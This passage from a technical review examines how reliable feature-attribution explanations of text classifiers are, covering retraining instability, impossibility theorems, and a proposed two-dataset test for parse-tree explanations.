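The explanations became much less stable when Loncour and colleagues replaced "James" with a random word, so that the only clue to the second class was the absence of "John". For that class, the average correlation between one model's explanation and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7. LRP can't give relevance to a word that isn't there, so it spread small amounts over the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. The colours in a heat-map for the label "neither hateful nor offensive" may likewise look like reasons but mostly reflect position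 in the sentence.

Explanations that change when a classifier is retrained are not necessarily wrong, because the retrained classifier may use different words. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, found mostly low agreement between the explanations of speech classifiers that gave almost identical answers. Agreement was acceptable only when they removed whole words and the task depended on particular words. In the other cases, each classifier may have relied on a different part of the same redundant signal.

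*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that some of this is unavoidable. Suppose two words nearly always occur together, and the model from one training run relies more on the first while the model from another relies more on the second. A faithful ranking of the words must then reverse between the two models, so it can't also be stable unless it declares a tie, in which case it no longer ranks every feature. The proof, which was checked by computer, assumes only that two such models exist. It concerns a feature's overall importance to a model, not its role in one text.

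Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over many retrained models, which gives stable rankings with ties. That suits someone who wants to know which words predict the label in the data, but not a moderator who wants to know why the deployed classifier removed a post.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that applies even to a single model. It covers methods with two properties. The first is that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its average output over a set of baseline inputs $\mu$:

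$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

They call this "complete", a word that had a different meaning in the previous theorem. The second property, linearity, means that if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley Additive Explanations and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary over a range around its current value, and that some baseline values lie outside the part of that range the user asks about. It further assumes that the possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, as neural networks can be.

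Under these conditions, a rule that uses the scores to guess which of two ways the output responds to a small change in the feature, such as rising or falling, can do no better than a coin flip in the following sense. For any such rule and any two responses, the guaranteed success rate on models that respond one way plus the guaranteed success rate on models that respond the other way is at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

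An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the current value 1. Model A computes $f(x)=x$. Model B computes $3x$ up to $x=0.5$ and $2-x$ after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But if the feature rises to 1.2, A's output rises to 1.2 and B's falls to 0.8.

The theorem doesn't cover a word that can only be present or absent, because it applies only to features with more than a few possible values. But a similar problem arises when someone replaces the word with another. Suppose a one-word text scores 3 for "African" and 0 for a blank. The attribution for "African" is 3 whether "American" would score 3 or 0. A heat-map computed against a blank therefore can't show whether the classifier treats the two words differently, which was the question about KERM-HATE.

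This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't imply that such methods always fail on real classifiers. LIME lacks the first property, but Integrated Gradients has both and still found every planted token in the LSTM. Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a very simple family of models in which the sign of the score was wrong between a quarter and half of the time. In experiments with neural networks on tables and images, the two methods were close to guessing, but the tests included no text. The researchers advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, as in the swap of "African" for "American".

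Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reached a related result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, which examines whether an explanation narrows down which function the model could be computing. Gradients do not narrow this down if the model could be any differentiable function, but they can if the model is known in advance to be simpler. A planted shortcut provides some of that knowledge.

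### The missing test for parse trees

None of these tests gives a classifier of ordinary sentences a known grammatical reason for its decisions. In the closest test, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to recognise correctly nested brackets (*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*). Each bracket has a known partner, so a faithful method should find a strong interaction between the two. One Shapley-based method scored 0.56, hardly above the chance level of 0.5, when it replaced missing brackets with zeros, and a perfect 1.00 when it replaced them with the other type of bracket.

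They then took a RoBERTa model that judged whether sentences were acceptable and compared its interactions with the links of dependency trees. Here zeros gave some of the best results (0.75 for the same method), so the findings on brackets did not hold for English. The right answer was also no longer known, since the model may not have relied on those links.

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) has the same limitation. LRP gave the subject more relevance than other words where the networks were good at choosing between singular and plural verbs. This is encouraging, but it does not establish that the networks chose the verb form because of the subject.

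A proper test of parse-tree explanations needs two datasets with the same sentences but different labels. In the first, the label depends on who acts. It is A if the baker does something to the pilot and B if the pilot does something to the baker. In the second, the label depends on one word. It is A if the sentence contains "today" and B if it contains "yesterday".

| Sentence | Label by actor | Label by day |
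|---|---|---|
| The baker thanked the pilot today | A | A |
| The pilot thanked the baker today | B | A |
| The pilot was thanked by the baker yesterday | A | B |
| The baker was thanked by the pilot yesterday | B | B |

The full set would combine each of the four arrangements with both days and use many different verbs. Every word in the actor dataset would then be equally common under both labels, and guessing the label from which noun comes first would be right only half of the time. A classifier would have to combine the nouns with their places in the sentence.

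Before examining any explanation, the researcher must check that each classifier is almost always right on new verbs, and preferably on a new construction such as "It was the baker who thanked the pilot". KERMIT might fail this check, since swapping two nouns barely changes its vector. If it did, there would be no right explanation to look for, but the researcher would learn something about how well KERMIT can use syntax.

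For the day classifier, a faithful constituency-tree explanation must put nearly all the relevance on subtrees that contain "today" or "yesterday", even after the two nouns are swapped. For the actor classifier, it must put almost none there. Swapping the nouns must change the relevance only of subtrees that join a noun to its role, such as the whole phrase "by the baker". The word "baker" occurs in every sentence, so its own score should not change.

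The test has to use KERMIT's scores for subtrees, because the colours of a heat parse tree don't distinguish a combination from its parts. An explanation based on a dependency tree would have to give the highest scores to the links between the verb and the two nouns in the actor dataset, and to the day word in the other dataset. SyntaxShap scores only words, so it could pass only on the second dataset.

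Because the two explanations of a sentence use the same tree, comparing them removes the advantage that some nodes get from their position. If the tree is coloured similarly for both classifiers, the colours come from the sentence and not from the decision. Training each classifier ten times, and ten more times on random labels, would show how large a difference to expect by chance. The researcher should begin with the parse-tree branch alone, because BERT could solve both tasks without that branch.

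No published study appears to have run this test on heat parse trees or any other explanation drawn on a parse tree. Loncour and colleagues come close to the single-word half of the test with "John" and "James", but they don't use trees. For the other half, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, provide generated sentences with two labels, one for whether the main verb ends in "-ing" and one for whether the sentence contains "the". They used these sentences to find out which kind of rule RoBERTa tends to learn, but the same sentences could be used to test explanations.
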